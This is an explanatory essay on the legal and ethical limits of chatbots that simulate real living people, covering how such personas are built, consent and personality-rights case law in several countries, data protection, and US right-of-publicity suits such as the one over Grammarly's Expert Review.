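# Legal and ethical limits on simulating real living people in chatbots

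## How a chatbot comes to speak as a real person

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how text continues. It can write in the first person as almost anyone. A persona chatbot is one that somebody has instructed or trained to speak as a particular character instead of as a general assistant. Many of these characters are fictional. Others are real-person personas, which users can identify as a specific living individual, such as a politician, an actress, a novelist or somebody's former colleague. That individual may not have agreed to the chatbot or know that it exists.

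Some people object to real-person personas because the person imitated has not consented, others because a company makes money from somebody else's name and voice. Defenders say that imitating people is a form of speech and that the law should leave it alone. Others would have the law punish only falsehood. Some law supports each of these views, and much of it is older than chatbots.

Developers distinguish real people from invented ones less sharply than lawyers do. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, puts public figures and fictional characters in one category, the "character persona", and lists biographies, novels and films together as source material.

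### From one sentence to a cloned voice

The simplest way to make a chatbot speak as a real person is to ask it to. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only a public figure's name and an instruction to speak and answer as that person. The model had to draw everything else from its training text. This works far better for a film star with decades of press coverage than for a dentist in Leeds, about whom that text contains almost nothing.

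Li and colleagues collected 23,536 interview transcripts of 1,000 public figures to measure what each further ingredient adds. They built personas from the older interviews and tested them on questions from the most recent fifth, mainly for 100 figures with large archives. Three AI judges checked whether each answer contradicted facts or opinions in those recent interviews. The judges differed in strictness, finding contradictions in 7, 16 and 20 percent of the name-only persona's answers.

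A longer prompt (the text that the model receives before it answers) can add a biography. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the first paragraph of a person's Wikipedia article and told it to reply in about 200 words, in a conversational tone, without giving the person's name. They had it answer questions from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, as 112 of the programme's panellists. The model produced a usable answer every time and never declined on ethical grounds. About half of the answers differed in content from what the panellist had said on air, and about a third resembled it.

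Li and colleagues also found that biography contributes little. A Wikipedia profile left the contradiction rate almost unchanged under two of their three judges. But when they pasted 1,000 of the person's own past questions and answers into the prompt, the rate fell to between 6 and 12 percent.

Most prompts cannot hold everything a talkative public figure has said, so developers often use retrieval. The system stores the person's published words in an archive and converts each archived question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts a user's question the same way, finds the closest matches and pastes those passages into the prompt. With the 100 closest passages, Li and colleagues' personas came 0.25 to 0.40 points closer to the real answers on a five-point scale than the name-only version did. The gain depended heavily on whether the person had covered the subject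 before. It was about half a point or more on the quarter of questions most like something in the archive, but 0.14 to 0.24 points on the least familiar quarter.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a person's words, which adjusts its internal settings until it tends to continue text as that person would. The developer then doesn't need to supply those words with each question. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, who was then alive and answered ten philosophical questions himself for comparison.

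Fine-tuning reproduces a person's style better than the content of what they say. Li and colleagues tuned a small open model separately for each of 100 people. Each tuned version's personality scores were slightly closer to the real person's than when the researchers pasted 100 quoted answers into the prompt, but contradictions rose from 13.8 to 16.6 percent. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, found a similar split using about 72,000 of one volunteer's private messages, spanning ten years. Fine-tuning reproduced the volunteer's brevity and casual tone, while retrieval recovered specific tastes recorded in the messages. Asked about films, the fine-tuned version gave a short, breezy reply about mysteries and science fiction, while the retrieval version named *The Lord of the Rings*. Combining the two methods worked best.

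A private person is no harder to copy than a celebrity once somebody has their messages. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a persona of one of their own team from ten years of chats. Such archives also contain other people's messages. They note that when one commercial assistant gained access to users' message archives, the strongest public objection was made on behalf of the people those users had chatted with, who had never agreed.

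A cloned voice can be added to any of these. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned the voices of 100 public figures with a commercial tool, using one recording of each person. The recordings averaged under 12 seconds. Listeners judged a clone and a genuine recording to be the same speaker in 59 percent of responses, compared with 69 percent for two genuine recordings of one speaker. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), the figure for clones was about 80 percent. Video tools can also animate a photograph so that the lips follow the speech. Adding a voice or a face makes the words seem to come from the person but doesn't make them more accurate.

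### What the model has to invent

With enough material, a developer can reproduce a person's style and stated views. The model has no source for the person's private opinions or reactions to very recent events, but it will normally answer questions about them anyway, in the same confident first person.

Some of the results are plain errors. One public figure had told an interviewer that they consumed "about 800 milligrams a day" of something, but Li and colleagues' retrieval persona put the amount at 100 to 250. It also invented plans for a celebration and reversed a stated belief. Contradiction rates understate the problem because judges were told to mark an answer as neutral if the record did not cover the point, so an invented opinion on a subject the person has never discussed would not count as a mistake.

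A chatbot meant to speak as a real person often answers more like an average person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with those of the individuals they were meant to copy, and in many set-ups the models' answers stayed close to what people in general would say. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies in which personas built from more than 500 survey answers per participant correlated only weakly with that participant's responses (r = 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match).

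*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports more encouraging results for personas built from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, they scored 0.83, where 1 means predicting people's answers as well as those people reproduced them two weeks later. But personas given only demographic facts scored 0.74, which means much of the apparent likeness came from knowing what sort of person was being simulated.

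### Simulation and impersonation

Simulation means producing what a person might say, whether or not anyone is misled. Impersonation is simulation that leads someone to think the person is speaking or has approved the words. The definition includes approval because a user who knows that a machine is typing may still assume that the famous person named on the product agreed to be included.

The same text can be a simulation or an impersonation, depending on what the audience has been told. Herbold and colleagues let their survey participants believe that every answer came from the broadcast, and revealed the truth only at the end. The ChatGPT answers were impersonations until then, but a notice above them would have made them simulations. Readers' responses also depend on whether they know the person. In the test by Guo and colleagues, five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer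 often preferred the machine's answers to the real ones, while seven of the volunteer's acquaintances picked the real ones most often. These groups are tiny, and knowing the person is not a reliable safeguard. In 20 live chats, people who knew the imitated researcher told him apart from the program of Wellyanto and colleagues only 13 times, which could be chance.

A simulation can also become an impersonation after it leaves the chatbot, for example when someone posts a screenshot of a labelled conversation with the label cropped out.

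### Who may be responsible

At least four parties may shape what a real-person persona says. The user who creates it chooses the person and writes the instruction. The platform that hosts it, as Meta and Character.AI have hosted celebrity chatbots, shows it to other people, may earn money from it and can take it down. The company that trained the model supplied most of the persona's information about a famous person, and decides through training and filters whether the model will play living people at all. Sometimes the person, or an agent who controls the rights, has granted a licence. That licensor may have approved a narrower product than the one that appeared, or may share the blame if an approved persona misleads its users.

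How much each party contributes depends on how the chatbot is built. If the user writes a one-line instruction, the model company supplies nearly everything else. If the chatbot uses retrieval, someone had to assemble the archive it draws on, and that party is easier to find. One company often fills several roles.

Li and colleagues withheld their transcripts, list of names and trained models, citing risks including impersonation and unauthorised commercial use. They conceded that others could still misuse the general method.

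Developers sometimes build a chatbot of a living person before getting permission. According to a Politico report reproduced on downes.ca, researchers in Beijing and Wuhan spent two months building a "virtual Seligman" from the writings of the living American psychologist Martin Seligman, at first without asking him. Seligman was impressed and shared it with family and friends.

### Claims, remedies and the place of suit

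The lawyer would bring a civil claim, which is a lawsuit by one private party against another, rather than a criminal prosecution, which the state brings. US states are adding both civil and criminal liability for some AI copies of a person's identity, according to Wiley Rein's *Is This Real?*, a law firm's overview from September 2026. A successful claimant can usually ask for damages, which are money to compensate for the harm, or for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction may be more useful against a chatbot, since the chatbot can stay in use while the parties argue about damages.

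In 2023, a company called Forever Voices offered a talking imitation of Taylor Swift that would write a song with the user or send a personal greeting. BCLP's *Partner Quoted in ‘Wall Street Journal’ on Risk of Right of Publicity* (2023) reports that the lawyer Erik Kahn saw a possible violation of the right of publicity, which in most US states lets people control the commercial use of their identity. He also saw a risk of defamation, which is a false statement of fact, communicated to others, that harms someone's reputation.

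The person a chatbot imitates, its user, the platform and the model company may be in four different countries. The makers of the virtual Seligman, for example, were in China. Where the person sues can decide the outcome, because a court needs authority over the defendant before it can hear the case, and it must settle which country's law applies. Karabegovic (2026), comparing the law on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people), concluded that EU law protects people more broadly than US law, especially against posts on social media. A judgment from one country may also be unenforceable in another. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, US courts refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protection for free speech. Politico, in a passage that beSpacific quotes, also judged that a proposed US law on digital likenesses would be "largely powerless"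 against AI technology worldwide.

### Four test cases

The following cases are invented. In none of them has the imitated person given permission.

Case A is a free, text-based chatbot that mocks a sitting head of government. A comedian made it by writing a few lines of instructions on a public platform, and a label above every conversation identifies it as an AI parody. The chatbot boasts, dodges questions and announces absurd policies.

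Case B is a writing coach that bears a living author's name. Subscribers pay a monthly fee, upload their drafts and receive criticism in the author's manner. The company generates this criticism using retrieval from her books and interviews, and she has never seen the drafts. The nearest real product is Grammarly's "Expert Review". According to Beers in *Thousands of AI-written, edited or 'polished' books are being sold*, it offers feedback in the voices of various authors and has drawn a class action.

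Case C is a voice companion modelled on an actress. The app's maker cloned her voice from a recorded interview and instructed the model to flirt. The app's users know they are talking to a machine, but they hear a voice her friends would recognise, saying things she has never said.

Case D is a voter-information chatbot that answers in the first person as a candidate for office. A civic group built it from the candidate's public record of speeches, votes and campaign documents, and most of its answers stay close to that record. Then a factory in the district closes, and before the candidate has commented, a voter asks the chatbot, "What do you intend to do about it?"

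## The view that simulation requires the person's consent

On this view, nobody may make a chatbot speak as a living person without that person's consent. A person's name, face, voice and way of talking are part of who they are, and their dignity includes deciding when to speak and what to say. Simulating them without consent takes that decision away, even if the chatbot is free to use, is clearly labeled and never produces anything damaging.

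Suppose a man builds a chatbot of a colleague from ten years of her messages and asks it for advice about his marriage every evening. He shows it to nobody and always knows it is a program. The colleague has lost no money, and nobody thinks worse of her. Many people in her place would still say he should have asked her permission. That reaction makes sense if simulation requires consent, but not if simulation is wrong only when the person loses income or an audience is deceived.

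But people imagine what others would say all the time, and rehearsing an argument with your mother does not wrong her. A defender of the consent view has to explain why a chatbot is different. The best answer is probably that a chatbot replies to anyone who opens it, on subjects the person might refuse to discuss and in relationships the person never entered. This answer is more convincing for a public chatbot than for the colleague's, which has one user.

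Personality rights, found mainly in civil-law countries (those whose private law rests on a general code), give much of this view legal force. They protect a person's name, image, voice, honour and dignity, so a claimant does not always have to prove financial loss. China's older civil statute forbade using someone's portrait for profit without consent. Article 1019 of the current Civil Code, in force since January 2021, forbids making, using or publishing a person's portrait without consent, whether or not anyone profits, unless another law allows it.

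### He v. an AI technology company

The Beijing Internet Court applied these rights to an interactive persona in a case about a bookkeeping app. According to the court's English digest, hosted by China Daily, a Shanghai company ran the app, which let users create an "AI companion" to chat with. Users chose the companion's name, profile picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend, sister or mother. Many based their companion on the plaintiff, a public figure whom the court identifies only by the surname He, and uploaded photographs of the plaintiff as the profile picture.

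Besides storing what users had made, the company used software to group the "He" companions together and recommend the character to other users. It also offered a "training" function that let users submit phrases, pictures and animations that suited the character. Some users reviewed the submissions, and the company's software then screened and sorted them into a collection for that character. During a chat, the app picked material from the collection to match the topic and the character's personality. The material included "sultry phrases", according to a translation in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*.

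The company in effect asked the court to treat it as a neutral host. It argued that users had done everything the plaintiff complained of. They had named the companion, uploaded the photographs and written the lines. It also noted that its user agreement prohibited infringing other people's rights and that it had deleted the companion after the plaintiff sent a notice.

The court refused, reasoning that a company stops being neutral when it builds its own purposes into a product's rules and algorithms, and these directly determine what the product mainly does. This company had organised and encouraged users to produce the infringing material and had then used it in its service, so the court held it liable as a provider of content. The digest adds, as a practical reason, that a developer is better placed than an ordinary user to get the person's permission.

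The court found that the company had infringed the plaintiff's rights to their name and image, as well as the general personality right, which covers interests in freedom and dignity that those specific rights leave out. The court needed the general right because the companion did more than use the plaintiff's name and photograph. Users could choose any relationship with the character and adjust how it talked until it felt like contact with the real person, all without the plaintiff's consent. The general right matters most for text-only chatbots, which may use no picture or voice.

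The company had to apologise and pay 203,000 yuan for economic loss, expenses and mental distress. It appealed and then withdrew the appeal. China's Supreme People's Court included the decision in a list of "typical cases" on 11 April 2022 (Yu, 2022, *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights*). Such cases guide lower courts but do not bind them.

The judgment strongly supports the consent view, but it doesn't establish that simulation always requires consent. The users had made the companions themselves and presumably knew they were not texting a celebrity, so the absence of deception did not protect the company. But the app was a commercial product, its lines were flirtatious, and the court stressed how real the conversation felt. The judges would have had less to object to in a free, plainly labelled chatbot that discussed a topic such as tax policy.

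The technology was also simpler than today's. The companion drew on lines that users had submitted, whereas a large language model writes new ones, so the company behind the model would find it harder to argue that users supplied the content. But a platform that only lets a user type one instruction, without recommendations or a training function, does less organising than this company did.

### When an AI voice belongs to someone

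Article 1023 of the Civil Code extends the protection of a person's image to the voice. The Beijing Internet Court applied this to cloned voices in Yin, decided on 23 April 2024. Yin, a voice actor, had made a recording for a media company. The company passed it to a software firm, which used it to build a text-to-speech product that spoke in his voice. Another company bought the product and offered it on its own platform, and Yin came across his voice in strangers' videos.

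Under the court's test, an AI voice falls under the speaker's rights if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can connect it with that person by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The court tested the product and found its voice highly consistent with Yin's. The media company owned the copyright in the recording Yin had made, but that did not give it the right to license an AI copy of his voice.

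Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. According to a case summary published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the court set his loss at 250,000 yuan and ordered the media company and the software firm to pay it. The platform had to apologise but paid nothing, because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and had no reason to doubt the licence. On this reading, a company can wrong someone without being at fault, because the person never agreed. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court linked the voice to personal dignity when it designated Yin's case as typical in May 2025.

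An image can infringe a person's image right even if only a small audience recognizes them. In another case that China IP Law Update translated, a man named Sun used AI to turn the profile picture of Cheng, a fellow member of a photography chat group, into an anime image of a scantily clad woman. Group members could tell who it was, so Sun had infringed her image right. He also sent her grotesque versions privately, including one with three arms. The court held that these violated her dignity, and so her general personality right, even though nobody else needed to see them and nobody could have mistaken them for photographs. The case shows that an obvious fake can be unlawful, but because it involved humiliation, it doesn't show that a harmless simulation would be.

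### Germany and France

Since 1907, section 22 of Germany's Art Copyright Act has allowed others to distribute or publicly display a person's portrait only with that person's consent. Section 23 makes exceptions, mainly for pictures from contemporary history, but they don't apply if publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown. Both sections cover portraits, so neither restricts a chatbot that simulates a person only in text.

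The general right of personality gives broader protection. The Federal Court of Justice recognised it in 1954 in a dispute about words, relying on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. A newspaper had received a lawyer's formal demand for a correction, cut parts of it and printed the rest among its readers' letters, as if the lawyer had been expressing his own opinion.

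The Soraya case is an even closer precedent for chatbots. A magazine printed a journalist's invented interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages of 15,000 marks. Seven years later it ruled against the politician Erhard Eppler on the facts of his complaint, but stated the principle more generally. The right protects people against having words attributed to them that they never spoke, if those words distort the image of themselves that they have chosen to present.

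A persona chatbot is designed to produce statements in a person's name that the person never made. Readers of the invented Soraya interview, however, believed she had given it, so it was an impersonation. The German decisions leave room to argue that a prominently labelled chatbot is different, since a reader who knows a machine wrote the words may not attribute them to the person.

Article 9 of the French Civil Code protects private life, and the courts have developed a right to one's image from it. If someone uses a person's image without permission, that person can usually obtain compensation without proving a separate loss, although the right is limited in news reporting and public debate.

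French criminal law is narrower. Since May 2024, Article 226-8 of the Penal Code has made it an offence to publish algorithm-generated visual or audio content representing a person's image or words without their consent, but only if the content is neither obviously artificial nor expressly labelled as such. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the content is published online. A separate offence covers sexual deepfakes published without consent, even if they are labelled. For other content, a clear label is a defence to the criminal charge, though not necessarily to a civil claim. Denmark's bill on digital imitations also makes consent the default requirement.

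### Film actors and chatbots in the Indian courts

India has no statute on personality rights. Its High Courts have developed these rights through case law, drawing on privacy, dignity and commercial reputation, mostly in suits by film stars. At least two of the resulting orders mention chatbots.

In the Delhi High Court's *Jaikishan Kakubhai Saraf alias Jackie Shroff v. The Peppy Store & Ors* (2024), the actor Jackie Shroff sued sellers of posters and T-shirts, several video makers and a company hosting an unlicensed chatbot of him. In a short paragraph on the chatbot, the judge noted that users could chat with it and that it replied as Shroff would, and took the preliminary view that this violated his personality rights. The order barred the company from using the chatbot commercially without his consent.

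The same judge considered a YouTube video with 1.3 million views much more carefully. Its maker had combined clips of Shroff's interviews and added sunglasses, a gold chain and the caption "Thug Life". Shroff's lawyer called this derogatory. The judge looked the phrase up, concluded that it was arguably a compliment, and worried that blocking such videos would stifle free expression. He declined to act until he had heard from the video's maker. No lawyer for the chatbot company appears in the order, and the judge did not ask whether its product might also be a form of expression.

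The actress Sonakshi Sinha obtained a broader order from the Delhi High Court in March 2026, in *Sonakshi Sinha v. Character Technologies Inc & Ors*. The defendants included the companies behind Character.AI and JanitorAI, where users create characters by writing a description. Character.AI users can also upload audio to give a character a voice. Sinha complained of several chatbots that spoke as her, some of which produced obscene replies. The judge barred the defendants from using her name, image, voice or "any other attribute of her persona" for commercial or personal gain without consent, including through AI chatbots, and gave the companies 36 hours to remove five named links.

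The judge made that order *ex parte* (without hearing the other side), after excusing Sinha from giving the chatbot companies advance notice. The only defendant with a lawyer present was a domain-name registrar. The order is also interim, which means it rests on a first impression of the evidence and applies while the case continues, so neither it nor the Shroff order is a final ruling that a chatbot of a living person is unlawful.

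Other film actors have brought similar cases. *Bombay High Court Protects Personality Rights Of Kartik Aryan* (Benwal, 2026) reports an interim order of 15 April 2026 against AI-generated content that the judge considered obscene and damaging to the actor's brand.

Indian lawyers have heavily criticised these orders. SpicyIP's *A Course Correction That Wasn’t* (2026) argues that Delhi judges increasingly grant injunctions once a person is identifiable, without asking whether anyone was misled or the defendant took commercial value. Someone who holds the consent view would hardly see this as a defect, because on that view the wrong is roughly that of simulating an identifiable person without their consent.

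The procedural complaint is harder to answer. SpicyIP's *Delhi HC's Orders in Sadhguru & Ankur Warikoo Cases* (2025) points out that when only the celebrity is in court, nobody raises satire or public interest. The platforms that do appear argue about how to comply and do not defend their users' rights. Bar and Bench's *Fame, commerce and free speech* adds that such orders have no value as precedent.

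Some judges have begun to narrow these sweeping orders. Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, examines five Delhi orders made between 4 and 13 August 2026. The actress Janhvi Kapoor had asked for relief against 6,884 web addresses. Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani told her lawyers to sort them into categories and granted immediate relief against the 552, about eight percent, that were grossly vulgar or pornographic. He postponed deciding on addresses that made money from her name or used it to sell goods. In an older suit brought for Aaradhya Bachchan, the daughter of two film stars, he granted no relief and asked whether fake news or defamation violates any intellectual property right. In the same fortnight, another judge gave Khushi Kapoor a sweeping order of the earlier kind.

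Bhambhani also heard a suit by Alakh Pandey, a teacher who founded an education company. *Personality Rights Can't Extinguish Caricature, Lampooning Or Parody* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports the judge's warning that personality rights should not "extinguish an entire genre of expression". He protected Pandey against sexually vulgar portrayals, unlicensed money-making and impersonation. A free chatbot clearly labelled as a simulation might fall outside all three, so these orders are moving away from a general requirement of consent.

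### What data-protection law adds

Data-protection law gives people rights over information about them, whether they are private individuals or film stars. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version define personal data as any information relating to an identifiable living person. This clearly includes an archive of someone's interviews or messages that a chatbot retrieves from. It may also include the chatbot's replies, if they convey something about the real person.

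The law does not always require consent. A company can rely on other grounds, including a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The law also exempts purely personal or household activity, which might cover the man who consults a copy of his colleague, and it makes allowances for journalism and art. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as political opinions or details of someone's sex life, but less strict if the person has clearly made the information public.

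A company that processes personal data must keep it accurate and correct mistakes, but this duty is hard to apply to persona chatbots. If a chatbot simulating a novelist says she has given up meat when she has not, the statement is false about her. The company might argue that it is still an accurate record of what the simulation produced, and labeling the output as simulated strengthens that argument. The argument is weak if users rely on the chatbot to learn what the novelist thinks.

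The right to erasure lets a person demand deletion of their data in some circumstances, for example when the company has no lawful ground for keeping it. Deletion is simple if the persona draws on a retrieval archive, but much harder if the model learned about a famous person from its training text, since that information has no separate location in the model. A filter that blocks the person's name is easier to add, but it leaves the information in place.

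A Chinese case shows why a claimant might want a data claim as well as an image claim. A company turned clips by Liao, a video blogger, into face-swapping templates and offered them to paying users. The templates kept his costume, movements and lighting but replaced his face with someone else's. The court held that viewers would not recognise Liao, so his image right did not apply, according to China IP Law Update's translation. But the company had processed his facial information without his consent to make the swap, and he won an apology and compensation on that ground.

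Draft rules on "digital virtual humans" from China's internet regulator would require separate consent before a service uses sensitive personal information to model someone, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). The service would also have to delete a person's information if they withdrew consent. The draft defines a digital virtual human as a virtual image that simulates human appearance, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), so it probably doesn't cover text-only chatbots.

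Britain has no general personality right, which makes data-protection law more important there. A pending claim may show how far that law reaches. Jess Asato is a Labour member of parliament who has criticised the spread of deepfake pornography. In January 2026 somebody used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create pictures of her in a bikini. She filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). The report says the claim is for misuse of private information under the Data Protection Act, although English law usually treats misuse of private information and breach of data-protection law as separate claims.

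Asato wants damages and a precedent that companies are liable for how they design AI systems. She compared Grok to a car with a manufacturing fault, where a later recall does nothing for people already hurt. xAI said in January that it would stop Grok users from editing pictures of real people to undress them.

The claim concerns images, and nobody has alleged that Grok spoke as Asato. A court could rule in her favour because the pictures are sexual, and that ruling might have little bearing on a chatbot that discusses housing policy in an MP's name. Her argument about design would apply more easily to such a chatbot. It resembles the reasoning in the bookkeeping case, where the company could not put all the blame on its users because its own product had organised what they did.

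### Whether consent becomes a veto for the powerful

If simulating a person always required their consent, politicians and celebrities could forbid satirical simulations of themselves. They have more lawyers than the people who mock them and more reason to suppress an unflattering portrait, so they would license the chatbots that flatter them and sue over the rest. SpicyIP's *A Personality Too Spiritual for Satire?* (2026) describes an Indian example, in which the politician Raghav Chadha went to court over what the article regards as mere criticism, claiming that it infringed his personality rights.

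Defenders reply that personality rights are not absolute in any legal system that recognises them. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law covers Germany, France and Britain, weighs a person's private life against free expression. It considers, among other things, whether a publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is and how they have behaved towards the media before. German courts have weighed similar interests in cases about novels based on real people. In China, Article 998 of the Civil Code requires courts to consider both parties' occupations, the degree of fault, and the act's reach, purpose, method and consequences. The Beijing Internet Court drew on those factors when it excused a dating site whose fraud filter had wrongly flagged a user.

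Even in India, several judges have treated parody separately from other simulations. In a suit filed in 2025, the Delhi High Court told the plaintiffs to bring a separate action over videos labelled as parody, because the makers of those videos would have different defences. Guru Legal, a law firm's blog, describes an interim order in which a court required the removal of fake chatbots but declined to bar parody and satire.

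This reply is right up to a point, but if courts can allow a simulation that the person has refused, consent is only the starting point, and courts must still decide which reasons override a refusal. Starting from consent still matters because it requires a comedian to justify a chatbot of a politician, whereas a free speech rule would require the politician to justify removing it. A comedian with no money may give in before a court considers the case, and an order with a 36-hour deadline and no hearing has much the same result. The consent view is therefore safest where courts hear both sides first, or where they limit urgent orders to material such as sexual content, which has the weakest claim to public interest.

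### The four test cases

Cloning the actress's voice in Case C is the clearest wrong. Her friends would recognise the voice, which meets the test in Yin. Users carry on an intimate relationship with the persona, which was central to the bookkeeping case. It makes no difference that users know they are talking to a machine, because the complaint is that she never agreed to take part.

The writing coach in Case B is also wrong, even if its advice is excellent, because the company is selling criticism under the name of an author who did not write it. The text-only format rules out claims based on her face or voice, but she could still bring claims based on her name and her general right of personality. The company could offer the same advice without her name, so a court would have little to weigh against those claims.

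The consent view and the law built on it give different results in Case A, the parody of a head of government. On a strict reading of the view, the chatbot is wrong because the politician has not agreed to it. A court that weighs interests would very likely protect it, because the target holds high office, the mockery is political, the chatbot is clearly labeled and the comedian earns nothing. Someone who finds the strict verdict absurd has a reason to treat consent as a presumption rather than a condition.

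The voter-information chatbot in Case D is harder. Voters have a strong interest in the candidate's record, and she can't veto discussion of her votes. But the civic group could report that record in the third person. Speaking as her adds little information and becomes a serious problem when a voter asks about the factory. Any answer beyond "she has not commented" attributes to her a statement she never made on a current political question, which is what the German Constitutional Court described in Eppler's case. On the consent view, the group may publish everything she has said about factories but needs her permission before its chatbot tells a voter who asks about this one, "I will fight to reopen it."

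## The view that identity is a commercial asset

A second view treats a person's identity much like property. A name, a voice or a way of talking can help sell things, often because the person spent decades making it valuable, so anyone who sells it should pay them. The author in Case B might be happy for a company to simulate her criticism if she received a share of the subscriptions. This view mostly allows free, non-commercial imitation, since there is little to pay for when nobody is selling anything.

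In *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, likes the idea of AI tools that let readers converse with a book, because writers could license them. It objects to companies building such tools without a licence and taking the income first.

Tony Robbins, an American motivational speaker, already offered an authorised AI version of himself on his website for $99 a month. YesChat, a site with about 200,000 chatbots and subscriptions from $8 to $40 a month, offered unauthorised versions. In July 2025 Robbins's companies sued the two firms behind YesChat in a federal court in California, alleging "digital, commercialized impersonation and misappropriation", according to Mealey's *AI Chatbots Replicate Tony Robbins’ Protected Works, Motivational Speaker Says* (2025). They say the chatbots absorbed his seminars and compete with the authorised version. Neither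 firm had responded when the press first covered the suit. If the allegations are right, Robbins could lose customers to an imitation that is available for as little as $8 a month.

### From baseball cards to a robot in a wig

The phrase "right of publicity" comes from a lawsuit over baseball cards. One chewing-gum company had paid players for the exclusive use of their photographs, and a rival used pictures of the same players. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a federal appeals court in New York held that players could sell an exclusive right in the publicity value of their photographs. The court said that many prominent people don't mind exposure but would feel deprived if nobody paid them for it.

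California protects a person's identity through both a statute and a right developed by its courts. *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Berman, 2026), a complaint against the owner of Grammarly, lists the four elements of the court-made claim: the defendant used the claimant's identity, did so to its own advantage, had no consent and caused an injury. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was fooled, so labelling a chatbot as AI does not defeat the claim. The statute is narrower and covers knowing use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising.

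The court-made right grew well beyond that list. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The commercial did not use Midler's name, picture or actual voice, so the statute did not apply. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states still ruled for Midler, holding that a company may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

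Four years later the same court went further. Vanna White, who turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, had sued Samsung over a magazine advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, an evening gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on the show. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the court agreed with Samsung that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute. But it held that the court-made right protects identity, however an advertiser evokes it. Her claim went to a jury, which awarded her $403,000.

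This breadth matters for a text-only chatbot. Using the person's name is enough to identify them. If the company removes the name and sells conversations with "America's favourite horror novelist, from Maine", a claimant in California can still argue that everybody knows who is meant. *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983) is a helpful precedent because it concerned only words. A federal appeal court held that a toilet company took the television host Johnny Carson's identity by using the phrase that introduced him each night, although it used neither his full name nor his picture.

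New York's protection is narrower. Its Civil Rights Law covers a person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice", and its courts have refused to add a broader common-law right. The statute probably doesn't cover a text-only chatbot that imitates someone without using their name.

Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full court to rehear White's case, objected that the ruling gave her a right over anything that reminded viewers of her. The *Wheel of Fortune* set identified the robot as White, and she did not own the set. His objection is even stronger for prose, because writers learn by imitating one another, and a columnist who owned her style could sue younger columnists who imitated it. These cases protected people whom an advertiser had deliberately evoked to sell something, and none protected a style of writing by itself. That limit seems workable for chatbots too, because a developer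 who hides the person's name from users will often have left it in the prompt, where a court can find it.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly is a writing assistant with about 40 million daily users. Its owner, Superhuman, launched Expert Review in August 2025 for subscribers paying $12 a month. According to the complaint, a user who started the tool on a draft saw messages that Grammarly was reading the text and finding experts to review it. A line such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" then appeared, with a short description of her career. Comments appeared beside particular passages, each with an expert's name and a brief suggestion such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, and another button produced sample text to insert.

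The experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and hundreds of journalists, academics and lawyers, none of whom had been asked. Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, tested the feature after learning that he was in it. For a colleague's report about a protest, the feature suggested, under the name of the investigative journalist John Carreyrou, opening with sensory imagery such as "chalk dust in the air". Newton thought this was bland and saw no reason to put Carreyrou's name on it except that people want to write like Carreyrou, not like Grammarly.

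Angwin, an investigative journalist in New York, found out from Newton's article. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026), she describes a suggestion made in her name for a news story about hospital websites sending patients' data to Facebook. It replaced the opening sentence with an anecdote about an invented patient called Laura, which a reporter could lose her job for printing.

She sued on 11 March 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, on behalf of herself and everyone in the United States whose name the tool had used without consent. Two of her four claims rest on California's statute and court-made right, and another seeks Superhuman's unfair profits. The remaining claim relies on sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written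 consent. Section 51 lets that person sue for an injunction and damages, and a jury may also award punitive damages if the defendant acted knowingly.

The New York claim fits the facts well because the statute covers names, and Grammarly displayed names inside a paid product without those people's written consent. The California claims may depend on which state's law applies. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, writes that most courts apply the law of the place where the imitated person lives, which for Angwin is New York. Angwin's lawyers stress that Superhuman built the tool at its San Francisco headquarters.

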